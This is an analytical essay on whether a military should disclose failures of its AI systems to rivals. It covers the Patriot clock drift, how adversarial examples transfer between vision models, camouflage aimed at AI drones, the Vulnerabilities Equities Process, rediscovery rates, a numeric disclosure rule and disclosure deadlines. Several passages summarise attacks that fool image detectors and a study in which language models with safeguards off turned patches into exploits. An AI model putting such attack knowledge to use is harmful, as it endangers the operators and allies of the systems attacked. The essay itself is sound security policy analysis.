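Iraq might have learned that no Patriots were fired at the Dhahran Scud, which the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* reported that May. But a battery can fail to fire for many reasons, and the Army itself had needed recorded data from Israel to notice the drift. Iraq seems unlikely to have worked out the cause on its own in the two weeks between the Israeli warning and the attack.

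The Army's message of 21 February was roughly a condition report, and it failed to protect its own readers because it didn't say how many hours of running were too many. GAO found that restarting the system every few hours would have eliminated large shifts, and that a restart took 60 to 90 seconds. An instruction to do so would have protected the crews without explaining the binary arithmetic behind the fault. It would also have revealed the trigger condition to an enemy who intercepted it, since the obvious reason for regular restarts is that the fault grows with running time. But once the crews had obeyed, the enemy could have done very little with that knowledge. When an official assesses whether a flaw is still in fielded systems, a simple workaround that crews actually follow can count for almost as much as a repair.

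By 21 May 1991, less than three months after the attack, the public knew that a computer fault was to blame. GAO released the full account, with the table of errors, on 27 February 1992, a year after the corrected software reached Dhahran. The account explained exactly how the failure worked, but by then an enemy could gain almost nothing from it.

The Patriot's automation followed rules that programmers had written and did not use machine learning, so investigators could find the faulty calculation and work out how far off the gate would be after any number of hours. They could also be fairly confident that the flaw was confined to the Patriot, because it came from how its programmers had patched one program.

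### Why a report on one model can expose others

A machine learning system learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. An image detector might learn to recognise trucks from thousands of labelled photographs, and its developers often can't say which features it relies on. Small, deliberate changes to an image can make such a system give a wrong answer with high confidence. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. They also transfer, which *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) defines as misleading models other than the one they were made for, including models with a different design or training data.

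A report on one system may therefore help a rival attack several others, possibly including those of the reporting state's allies. How often such attacks succeed varies greatly between experiments.

The most careful measurements come from research on detectors of deepfakes, which are images of people that AI has made or altered. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors that differed in network design, earlier general training and the fakes they learned from. They then used two standard attack procedures to alter 2,000 fake images to fool each detector in turn, and tested the results on all the others. An altered image nearly always fooled the detector it was made for, but the average success rate against a different detector was only 7.21 per cent with one procedure and 19.52 per cent with the other.

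Success varied around those averages depending on how similar the two detectors were. With the first procedure, it was about 22 percentage points higher when the detectors had the same underlying network. With the second, it was about 21 points higher when they had the same earlier training and about 19 points higher when they had the same training images. Many developers adapt the same few public models, so two military systems can be closely related even if their owners have never exchanged anything.

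Mamede and colleagues also measured how often at least one of the altered versions of an image made on other detectors got past the target. The rate was 64.48 per cent, even after they excluded every detector that had the target's network or its complete set of training fakes. This is an upper limit, because a real attacker would not know in advance which version would work. Still, it suggests that hiding a model's design and training data is weak protection against an attacker who has many models to practise on and some way of seeing the results.

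In satellite imagery, transfer was much weaker. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* tested six models. On average, altered images cut the main accuracy score by 88.11 per cent for the model they were made for, but by only 4.43 per cent for other models. The largest drop between two different models was 26.59 per cent, for a pair that shared the component that first processes the image. In the opposite direction, the drop for that pair was 12.76 per cent. The paper warns against treating the low average as security, because stronger ways of making attacks transfer were not tested.

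Tests on drone images gave the opposite result. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) tested three detectors that find vehicles by combining ordinary and infrared pictures. A pattern made to fool one detector also fooled the other two about 59 to 91 per cent of the time. Using a second kind of camera did not prevent this, because the detectors' shared weakness was their reliance on agreement between the two pictures.

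These percentages are not directly comparable. The satellite figures measure lost accuracy, while the others count successful deceptions. The satellite experiment also allowed changes to each pixel only a quarter as large as those in the deepfake experiment. None of these papers provides a number that an official could use for a particular weapon. But the deepfake and satellite results both indicate that attacks transfer better between related models.

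An attack designed for one model can also work on a related model that does a different job. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), images made to defeat a model that locates objects also defeated a similarly built model that traces their outlines, cutting its accuracy score from 19.8 to 1.5. A report about a targeting system could therefore expose a mapping system built on the same network, and the official who clears the report may not know that the mapping system exists.

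The age of a failure report offers some protection, but not much. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patterns made to fool an old pedestrian detector on newer detectors. With several well-known older patterns, the newer detectors still found more than 95 per cent of pedestrians. The paper's own pattern, made for the same old detector, reduced this to about 64 per cent on one newer model and 67 per cent on another. An attacker can therefore still learn about a retired system's successors from its weaknesses if attack methods have improved since.

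These experiments may overstate what a typical failure report would give away, for two reasons. First, most of them alter digital images, and results can change outdoors. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that the arrangement that worked best on a computer was not the best once printed and photographed from above, even though they assumed full knowledge of the detector. Second, the experiments use inputs optimised to cause errors, whereas most accidents involve rain, glare or an odd camera angle. In the satellite experiments, random noise and small shifts of the image reduced accuracy by roughly 3 per cent at most. None of these papers measures how well an ordinary accident condition transfers from one model to another.

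The logs and data are the part of a report closest to an adversarial example, because they may contain the images on which the system failed. A rival could run those images through its own models to see which models also fail. That would be good for safety if the rival wanted to repair its systems, but a model that failed on the same images would also give the rival a stand-in on which to study the flaw in private. The name of the underlying model is more sensitive than the name of a conventional weapon, because the rival could use it to choose the stand-in.

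If the rival's own system has the same flaw, the reporting state may also lose a chance to exploit it, because the rival could fix it after reading the report. Some officials will see this as a drawback of disclosure. Considering it separately from the danger to their own systems would at least make clear which concern is behind an objection.

### Deceiving machine vision in war

Armies already try to fool one another's image-recognition systems without receiving failure reports. In 2023, Russia began laying car tyres on the wings and bodies of its bombers. The Aviationist's *Some Of The Russian Tu-95s Covered With Car Tires Miss Engines* (2023) discussed several competing theories about why, including makeshift armour against drones and an attempt to confuse missiles that compare sensor images with stored ones. It also noted that the tyres seemed to have changed how the bombers appeared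 in radar images.

A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tyres as an example of how computer vision fails. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* quotes Moore as saying that many models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. The outlet treats this as confirmation of Russia's purpose. Moore's remarks are better evidence of the effect on computer vision than of Russian commanders' intent, and they include no count of missiles that missed.

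Russia has also painted the outlines of bombers on the ground at an air base, and in 2026 it began painting trucks with bold white stripes or leaf-like shapes. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, writes that the effect remains unproven. The paint may affect infrared cameras less, human operators still make the decisions on many drones, and Ukraine could train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield has them. According to RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), the effect also depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms and on how thermal cameras are used.

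In UT Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains that the painted trucks confuse the drone's software because they no longer resemble the images it learned from. He expects any one paint scheme to have a "brief shelf life", because developers can retrain the software on thousands of pictures of painted trucks. AI experts cited in Chapple's Radio Free Europe article *Zebra Trucks* agree that vivid patterns do not work for long.

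How long a disclosed weakness stays useful to an attacker depends on how quickly the military can retrain its model. Moore described a case in which a military takes six months to teach its model about tyres on aircraft wings, and the enemy puts something else on the wings the next day. A rival could exploit a disclosed visual weakness in that military's model for half a year, and the repair might cover only the exact trick in the report. A military that can retrain in a few days has much less to fear from the same disclosure.

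Someone who tries to deceive a machine often can't tell whether the deception worked. If a missile misses a bomber covered in tyres, the cause may have been the tyres, jamming or a faulty fin. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, Édouard Maurin (2026), who fought in Ukraine and now runs a company that makes decoys, describes making a fake radio call in January 2025. Speaking from a command post, Maurin pretended to be in a trench that might already have been in Russian hands and called for help. Two minutes later a drone above the trench showed soldiers coming out to check, so the Ukrainians knew that the trick had worked. But the call deceived people, and Maurin calls the effect of deception on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". Maurin adds that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise a known fake.

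A failure report could confirm to a rival that a countermeasure had worked. Suppose a missile's owner reported, without giving a cause, that its seeker had failed to recognise a Russian bomber at a particular base on a particular night. Russia would know what had been on the wings that night, and so which of its experiments to repeat. The description of the event is normally the least dangerous part of a report, but before rating it harmless, an official should ask whether the rival was trying something at that time and place.

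## Deciding whether to disclose

After estimating how much a failure report would improve safety and how much it would help an attacker, an official still has to weigh the two. No military seems to have a public procedure for deciding whether to tell a rival about its own AI failures. The closest model is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which the US government uses to decide whether to disclose software flaws that its agencies find.

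### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA) finds an unknown flaw in a popular phone. If it tells the maker, the maker can patch the flaw. If it keeps quiet, it can use the flaw to break into foreign officials' phones, but everyone else with that phone stays exposed to any criminal or foreign government that finds the same flaw. In 2017 the White House defended deciding case by case whether to disclose such flaws, partly on the grounds that the government needs some secret tools against highly capable adversaries it might not otherwise detect.

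A board from ten departments and agencies makes the choice. Its members come from Defense (including the NSA and Cyber Command), the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy and the White House budget office. The NSA runs the board's secretariat.

The charter, which the White House published in November 2017, has four groups of criteria. The defensive criteria include how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find and exploit the flaw, how much harm that would do, and whether the maker would issue a patch that users would install. The board weighs these against the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, and considers whether the agencies could get the same result another way. The other two groups cover the damage to relations with industry and with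 other countries if people learned that the government had known about the flaw.

The charter favours disclosure unless there is a strong reason for secrecy, but it doesn't assign weights to the criteria, so two boards could reach opposite decisions on the same facts. The board can also choose a middle option, such as circulating advice on reducing the risk without describing the flaw, or telling allied governments in secret. If it keeps a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

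According to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public in fiscal year 2023, ten of them after reconsidering cases from earlier years. ODNI did not know how many of the 39 had since received patches. The number of flaws the government kept is secret, so the public can't calculate what share it disclosed. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, Congress's intelligence committees get a classified report with more figures, including how many flaws agencies found but excluded from review.

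Critics often complain about those exclusions. The charter lets agencies leave out flaws that are covered by agreements with partners or that matter to sensitive operations, and these may well include some of the most valuable ones. Other critics think the process leads agencies to disclose too much. Dave Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, and Matt Tait, who had worked for the NSA's British counterpart, argued in 2016 that disclosure deprives agencies of useful tools and does little for public security.

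### When the flaw is one's own

In a Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) case, the flaw is usually in someone else's product, and disclosure lets the maker fix it. Telling a rival about a flaw in one's own drone doesn't help fix the drone, so any benefit has to come entirely from how the rival responds.

When the NSA tells a phone maker about a flaw, it loses a way to attack others, but a military that tells a rival about a flaw in its own drone may also be giving the rival a way to attack it. The VEP board can withhold a flaw one year and disclose it the next, as it did with some of the 39, but a military can't take back a report it regrets sending and can only hurry the repair. This is a reason to lean towards waiting when the expected benefits and harms of disclosure are close, although accidents may happen in the meantime.

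The board would also need different members. The Commerce Department would have less to contribute, and the office that runs the drone programme would have more. Because an attack on one model can work on related models, someone would also have to represent allies that use similar systems. The VEP's question about other countries is mostly about embarrassment, whereas this board would have to ask whether disclosure would make an ally's drones easier to shoot down.

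One question carries over from the VEP almost unchanged: how likely is an adversary to find the flaw without help?

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Rediscovery means that another party finds the same flaw independently. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often this happens with software. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND report (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), studied more than 200 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from a private research group, covering 2002 to 2016. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76 per cent of the flaws in the group's stock in a typical year, 0.87 per cent in a typical 90-day period, and 40 per cent over the full 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average.

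*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) instead counted how often two separate parties reported the same flaw to the software's developers. Its first version gave a rate of 15 to 20 per cent a year, which Naked Security and others repeated, but that figure has since been corrected. *What You See Is What You Get* (Herr and Schneier, 2017) explained that many apparent duplicates in the records for Google's Chrome browser came from Google's own automatic testing software, or from one person reporting a flaw twice. It also withdrew a claim about how many of the NSA's secret flaws other people would find, because nobody outside government knows what those flaws are like.

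The revised paper gives these figures:

| Software | Flaws counted | Found by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The overall rate is still about twice RAND's, probably because the two studies looked at different kinds of flaws. RAND's came from a group that builds tools for breaking into systems. People who report bugs to Google or Mozilla (the maker of Firefox) often look for other flaws and use other methods, such as automatically feeding a program junk data until it crashes. RAND's sample is also small, and Herr and colleagues point out that only about 127 of its flaws had accurate dates.

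The study's figures are probably too low for the software it covered. It could count a second report only if it arrived before the patch became public, because hardly anyone reports a flaw after that. The records also have gaps. In 2014 a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm independently found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only the researcher.

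An official needs to know the chance of rediscovery before the repair is finished, and the repair might take three months rather than a year. The two studies' estimates differ much more over three months than over a year. RAND's figure is 0.87 per cent, but Herr and colleagues find 9.5 per cent for Chrome and 20.2 per cent for Android. In their data, most rediscovery happened within a month of the first report.

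Both studies count only discoveries that somebody disclosed, so neither measures quite what a military wants to know. An intelligence service that found a flaw in a rival's drone would keep quiet, and its discovery would not appear in such data. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes a similar criticism of RAND's study, which measures how often secret flaws become public rather than what critics of government secrecy worry about more.

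A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked hacking tools from the NSA. Of five serious flaws that the tools used, one had already been found elsewhere and patched. That is a rate of 20 per cent, but Herr and colleagues warn against trusting it because nobody knows how much of the NSA's stockpile the five represent. The leak also shows that a rival can learn about a flaw by stealing the file, so an estimate of whether the rival will find out anyway should include theft.

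### More searching by AI

AI tools now find many software flaws, and some developers think this has made duplicate reports more common. Lang (2026), who works on encryption at the software company Red Hat, wrote in April that separate groups using AI were reporting the same flaws before they became public. Lang was supporting another developer's view that people should treat any flaw found with a language model as already known, since anyone who asks a similar question will get a similar answer. A month later, Bagnall (2026) estimated in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that maybe a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, were being reported more than once.

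That is well above the 2017 rates, but it is one developer's impression. In another message in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), someone who had reported about a dozen flaws to a major project said they had not heard of a single duplicate. If a third of flaws had duplicates, the chance that 12 independent reports would all be unique would be less than 1 per cent. At the 12.7 per cent rate, it would be about 20 per cent. The project may not have checked for duplicates yet, but the two accounts are hard to reconcile unless duplicates are much more common in some software than in others.

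A rival is also less likely to find a particular flaw in a program that has many. If all the flaws are equally easy to find and the rival finds 30, its chance of finding any particular one is 50 per cent in a program with 60 flaws and 0.5 per cent in a program with 6,000. HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes, suggests in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* that flaws only seemed scarce because people found them slowly. It cites an AI model that filed 112 separate bug reports on Firefox in two weeks. A large supply of flaws should make duplicates rare, unless AI tools tend to find the same flaws first, roughly as Lang and Bagnall describe. The US government also seems to expect some overlap. Its new clearinghouse for security flaws, Gold Eagle, aims in part to reduce duplicate scanning, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.

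It isn't clear how much of this applies to weapons. Anyone can use an AI model to look for flaws in Firefox because its code is public, but a rival usually can't get the code of an American drone. AI has probably raised the chance of rediscovery most for military systems built on commercial or open models, which a rival can test in private, and much less for closed, purpose-built ones.

Although AI reduces what secrecy protects, it also makes a report with few details more dangerous. Bagnall notes that language models make it easier to create an exploit from a patch or an announcement. Similarly, a rival with good AI tools may need much less work than before to infer the trigger condition from a summary of the cause.

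### A rule with numbers

An official can put these judgments into a simple rule. Disclose a version of the report if:

G > q(1 − d)xK

G is the safety gain from disclosing that version. The right-hand side is the expected loss, where q is the chance that the version lets the rival build an exploit, d is the chance that the rival would have found the flaw on its own before the repair, x is the chance that the rival uses the exploit, and K is the loss if it does. G and K must be in the same unit, which could be money, lives or points on an arbitrary scale.

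The rule is a shorter version of the five questions about what a report gives an attacker, which covered whether a rival could exploit the flaw. The rule adds, as x, whether the rival would do so, since a country at peace may have a working exploit and never use it.

The numbers in the following example are invented. The chance of rediscovery, d, is 0.2 throughout, and the chance of use, x, is 0.1 in peacetime and 0.9 in war.

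| Version | G | q | K | Expected loss in peace | Net in peace | Net in war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full report before repair | 50 | 0.5 | 3,000 | 120 | −70 | −1,030 |
| Cause summary before repair | 30 | 0.05 | 3,000 | 12 | +18 | −78 |
| Full report after repair | 50 | 0.5 | 300 | 12 | +38 | −58 |

Sending the full report before repair has an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 3,000 = 120. This is more than the gain of 50, so the official should not send it. The cause summary's gain is 20 points smaller, but it is only a tenth as likely to enable an exploit, so it is worth sending in peacetime.

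After the repair, the loss from a successful attack falls to 300. Some loss remains because some units may have missed the update and related systems may have the same weakness. The full report then has the best result of the three, but its +38 leaves out the accidents that an earlier warning would have prevented. If those accidents amount to more than 20 points, the cause summary is the better choice. Strictly, d no longer applies once the repair is done, but setting it to zero raises the expected loss only from 12 to 15.

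All three versions fail in war. A notice might still pass because it gives an attacker almost no useful information. A full report after repair could also pass if the repair brought K below about 139.

### Which numbers matter most

In this example, the decision depends heavily on x, the chance that the adversary exploits what it receives. The full report is worth sending before repair only if x is below about 4 per cent. The limit is 25 per cent for the cause summary and about 42 per cent for the full report after repair.

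These limits apply to the whole period in which the rival could use the flaw, because the official can't recall the report if relations get worse. If there is a one-in-five chance of war before the repair is complete, the average chance of use is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. That is just high enough to make sharing the cause summary a bad idea, with a net result of about −1, even though it looked safe on the day the official sent it.

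The value of x is probably higher than the rate at which attackers exploit ordinary software flaws. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026 and could confirm attacks on only 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for flaws in general. If x were 1.3 per cent, even the full report before repair would be worth sending, with a net result of about +34. But attackers ignore most software flaws partly because they have so many to choose from, and a rival military that received a detailed report on one particular weapon would have a much stronger reason to use it.

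By contrast, the disagreement over rediscovery rates hardly affects the decision. The full report before repair has a value of about −99 with RAND's three-month figure for d, −70 with the Android figure, and −50 with Samba's one in three. The chance of rediscovery would have to reach about 67 per cent for the report to break even.

Rediscovery may matter even less than that, because it can reduce the gain from disclosure as well as the loss. If the rival would have learned how to fix its system by finding the flaw itself, the report adds to safety only when the rival would not have found the flaw. The factor (1 − d) then belongs on both sides of the rule and cancels out.

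The remaining inputs are guesses. Engineers can test q by giving the cause summary to a team that has not seen the full report and asking it to find the trigger condition. A war game can provide an estimate of K, although players disagree about what losing a drone squadron would mean. G is probably the hardest to estimate, because it depends on whether the rival has the same fault, believes the report and acts on it. Intelligence analysts can estimate x, but they have no record of past cases to check their estimates against.

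Because these inputs are guesses, an official should try a range of values and see whether the answer changes. If q for the cause summary could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.2, the net result runs from about +25 to −18, so the official doesn't yet have an answer and should test q next. Having different offices supply the inputs would also help. The people who run the drone programme know most about K, but they may be embarrassed by the failure and inclined to exaggerate the danger of telling anyone.

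### Openness that exposes

Arms control poses a similar problem. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that states seldom agree to limit weapons, even when an agreement would save both sides money, because the openness needed to verify compliance can also help one side attack the other. A state will refuse inspections that would make it too vulnerable, so an agreement is possible only if some level of openness reassures the other side without exposing too much.

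A failure report may therefore have no version that is both useful and safe, because the trigger condition that reassures the rival also exposes the system. If the cause summary in the example had a gain of 10 instead of 30, it would fail the rule too, and the official could send nothing before the repair except perhaps a notice.

States have sometimes found a level of detail that was safe to share with a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* gives two examples, although it uses them to make other points. Early permissive action links for nuclear weapons were simple enough for the United States to explain to the Soviet Union without revealing sensitive details of its weapons. The Open Skies Treaty allowed observation flights to carry only certified sensors, whose resolution the members had fixed in advance. Choosing between a notice, a cause summary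 and a condition report is a similar attempt to limit the detail an adversary receives.

Coe and Vaynman's argument may be too pessimistic about failure reports because a military can repair a flaw. The location of a missile base stays useful for years after inspectors learn it. But once a military has fixed its drones, knowing what triggered the failure is much less useful to an attacker, though it can still help the rival avoid the same accident.

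### How the rival might respond

The rule also assumes that G is positive, which may be wrong. A report reveals something about how capable the sender is, and the rival may respond by taking more risks with its own systems.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, study this with a mathematical model. Two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology. Each has some level of research capability and chooses how much to spend on safety, which slows it down. A state's performance, k, is its capability minus its spending on safety. The chance that state 1 wins is:

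e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

The number m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead matters. If state 1 is ahead by 0.2, its chance of winning is about 55 per cent when m is 1 and 88 per cent when m is 10. The winner then uses the technology, and the less it has spent on safety, the more likely it is to cause a disaster that hurts both states.

In this model, learning about a rival's capability can raise or lower risk. If the states learn that their capabilities are far apart, they compete less and can put more effort into safety, but if they learn that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. The model predicts that public knowledge of capabilities is less dangerous than private knowledge, except when the race is highly decisive.

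A failure report could make a rival rush or slow down. Suppose a rival believes it is far behind in autonomous boats, then reads that the leader's boats can't distinguish a patrol vessel from a warship in the rain. It may decide that it can catch up and cut its own testing short. If it had thought the two sides were level, it might instead conclude from the same report that it was ahead and could take its time. An official can include this effect in G. In the example, if the cause summary made the rival rush and the extra accidents subtracted 20 points, the summary's net result would fall from +18 to −2.

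It is hard to tell which effect is more likely for military AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be more decisive when a new technology refines an existing one, because effort then turns into results more predictably. Many upgrades to drones and targeting software are refinements, which suggests that openness could be risky. But their model has a single winner and one large prize, whereas militaries keep upgrading their drones, and no single upgrade decides who wins. The model also compares knowing a rival's overall capability with not knowing it. A report about one fault reveals much less than that, so both effects should usually be small. They would be larger if the report was about a system the rival had feared, or if the rival received enough reports to see a pattern.

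### What a low-risk rating for incident standards covers

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, rates protocols as one of the less risky areas for rivals to work on together and lists standards for AI incidents under that heading. This does not support sharing failure reports, though someone arguing for disclosure might cite it.

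They consider protocols low-risk because protocols record what all parties already know. No party has to reveal private information or give others access to its AI systems. For incidents, this would mean agreeing on what counts as one, which are serious enough to report, and what information goes to whom. They do not rate incident standards separately.

A failure report is different because it contains something the rival does not know. When assessing cooperation, Bucknall and colleagues include among the risks that it could expose sensitive information and that it could give a rival the chance to do deliberate harm. A condition report on an unrepaired drone would carry a high risk of both.

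Agreeing on the standards could still make a later decision easier. If two militaries had already settled what "unintended event" means and how serious one must be before they report it, the rival would learn more from a notice, and an attacker would gain nothing extra. In terms of the rule, G would rise and q would stay the same. The negotiations carry some risk, since states and companies often use standard-setting to advance their own interests. A government might push for a definition that covers the kinds of accident its rival tends to have but not its own.

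## Timing disclosure against the repair

In the worked example for the decision rule, the full report was too dangerous to send before the repair but was the best choice afterwards. An official therefore has to decide when to tell a rival, as well as what to tell them. People in cybersecurity have long dealt with the question of timing, and in November 2026 two well-known finders of software flaws changed their approach to it.

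### From report to publication

In the usual form of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw in software reports it privately to its maker, often with proof-of-concept code, a short program that demonstrates the flaw. The maker confirms the flaw, writes a repair (a patch) and releases it to users. The finder then publishes the details so that other engineers can test the patch and look for the same mistake in their own work.

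Any of these steps can stall. The AI company Anthropic uses its models to search open-source software for flaws and reports those that human reviewers confirm. By 2 November 2026, it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of patches for only 629 of them, about one in eight. A patch can also fail. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, writes in its policy FAQ (2019, updated since) that it has seen first patches that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw.

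When a military finds a fault in a drone it made, no outsider is waiting for the repair or threatening to publish the fault, so the military can withhold the report for as long as it likes.

### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

Software makers behaved much the same way when they could choose the date of publication. Google's researchers let them choose for more than a decade, and many repairs took over six months, while some never came. Google's Project Zero team therefore set a 90-day deadline. From 2021 it followed a "90 plus 30" policy. If the maker released a patch within 90 days, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch, to give users time to install it. If not, it published at the deadline, with up to 14 days' grace for a patch that was nearly ready.

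Makers usually met the deadline. Project Zero counted 1,927 flaws between February 2015, when the grace period began, and July 2025. Makers fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 within the grace period. Project Zero published the other 60 without a patch. It also mentions one maker that began responding 40 per cent faster and another that began issuing security updates twice as regularly.

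These figures are consistent with deadlines working, but there is no comparison group, and makers may have been getting faster anyway. Project Zero also accepts that some makers have dealt with its reports before other reports that had no deadline, so some of the gain may have come from delaying other repairs.

Project Zero defends publishing unpatched flaws by arguing that its reports usually describe only one part of a working attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could probably find a different flaw to use. This defence is weaker for weapons, because a rival facing one particular drone may have no other flaw to use. An official therefore can't assume that one more disclosure makes little difference.

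Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced a flaw's existence within about a week of reporting it to the maker. The announcement names the maker and the product and gives the date of the report and the deadline. Willis (2025), who announced the trial for Project Zero, called this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". It is meant for companies that build products on other companies' code and might not otherwise know that a repair is coming. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) supports the added pressure to patch but raises concern about needless panic, and notes that Google has an interest in making competitors' products look unsafe.

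The early announcement resembles the notice in a military's set of four versions, except that the announcement includes a deadline. A military that promised a rival the details of a drone's weakness in 90 days would also be suggesting how long the weakness might last. The military can set a date to review the decision but should keep that date out of the notice.

In November 2026, Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that the team would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch existed. The period falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's window from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Both organizations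 said their main reason was that AI has made it more likely that someone else will find the flaw during the wait.

Thirty days will be hard for many makers. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page, updated on 3 November, lists 57 reports from 2026 that makers had closed. Makers had closed half of these within 42 days, but only 19 within 30 days. Six other reports had passed their deadlines without a repair, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Makers told Project Zero that they might stop trying if they could not meet a deadline, which is partly why the change is gradual.

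Shorter disclosure windows protect software users because users can act on the warning by installing a patch or switching the product off. A military's users are its own crews and its allies, and it can warn them without telling a rival, so the case for shorter windows is not a reason to tell the rival sooner. If AI has made rediscovery more likely, the military should repair its systems faster.

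### How a repair reveals the flaw

An attacker can find out what a patch fixes by comparing the software before and after it. The attacker can often work out from the changed lines which input made the old version fail, and then write an exploit for machines that do not yet have the patch.

Turning a security patch into an attack used to take skilled people weeks. In 2017 the WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured how much faster Anthropic's AI models could do part of the job in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. They gave each model 18 security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, and copies of the program from before and after each patch, but no internet access. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote code that triggered the flaw for 14 of the 18, the first in about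 12 minutes. It then turned eight of these into working exploits, the first in just under an hour. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had put the repair for that first exploited flaw in its public code 18 days before the repaired browser was due to reach users.

Windows was a harder test because Microsoft does not publish its source code. Even so, the same model triggered 18 of 21 flaws within six hours. For eight of them, it built complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, for about $2,000 each on average. Companies that use Microsoft's automatic patching service typically take seven days to patch 90 per cent of their machines.

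Real attacks take more work than this. Xiao and colleagues switched off the models' safeguards and tested the Firefox component outside the full browser. They also told the models which changes were security repairs, whereas an attacker watching Mozilla's code would first have to identify them. Still, Silvanovich now plans as if the time from patch to exploit were zero, which is why Project Zero no longer gives users an extra month. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before sharing full technical details, down from 45.

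Military software has some protection here because its updates aren't posted publicly. A rival could still steal the update, or capture one drone with the old software and another with the new. If the drone uses a commercial model, the rival may be able to download both versions. Comparing the models' numbers directly would reveal little, since retraining can change millions of them at once. But the rival could run both versions on the same images and study those where the outputs differ. Units still waiting for the repair are therefore in somewhat more danger once the first units have it, even if the military has told the rival nothing.

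### Microsoft's early warnings to Chinese firms

The closest test of giving early warnings to a rival's companies is the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). Through it, Microsoft tells security firms about flaws shortly before releasing the patches, so the firms can protect their customers from the first day. At least a dozen Chinese firms belonged to it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2025).

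In July 2025, attackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the US agency that designs and maintains nuclear weapons. Some experts suspected from the order of events that a MAPP member had leaked the details.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | A researcher discovers a SharePoint flaw, later earning $100,000 for it |
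| 24 June, 3 July and 7 July | Microsoft notifies MAPP members |
| 7 July | Microsoft sees the first attempts to exploit the flaws |
| 8 July | Microsoft releases patches, which only partly fix the problem |
| About 18 July | Security firms notice a surge of attacks |
| 20 July | Microsoft issues an emergency update |

Satter's Reuters article *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* gives the dates of the notifications. *Ongoing SharePoint Exploits* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports that Microsoft linked the attacks to two Chinese hacking groups and a third group based in China. Beijing denied involvement.

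Nobody has publicly shown that there was a leak. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which runs the competition that paid for the discovery, made the case for a leak in SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*. He noted that the first MAPP notification goes out two weeks before a patch and that the attacks began on 7 July, before the patch was public. Microsoft investigated the possibility but told Bloomberg only that there were "multiple working theories on the cause".

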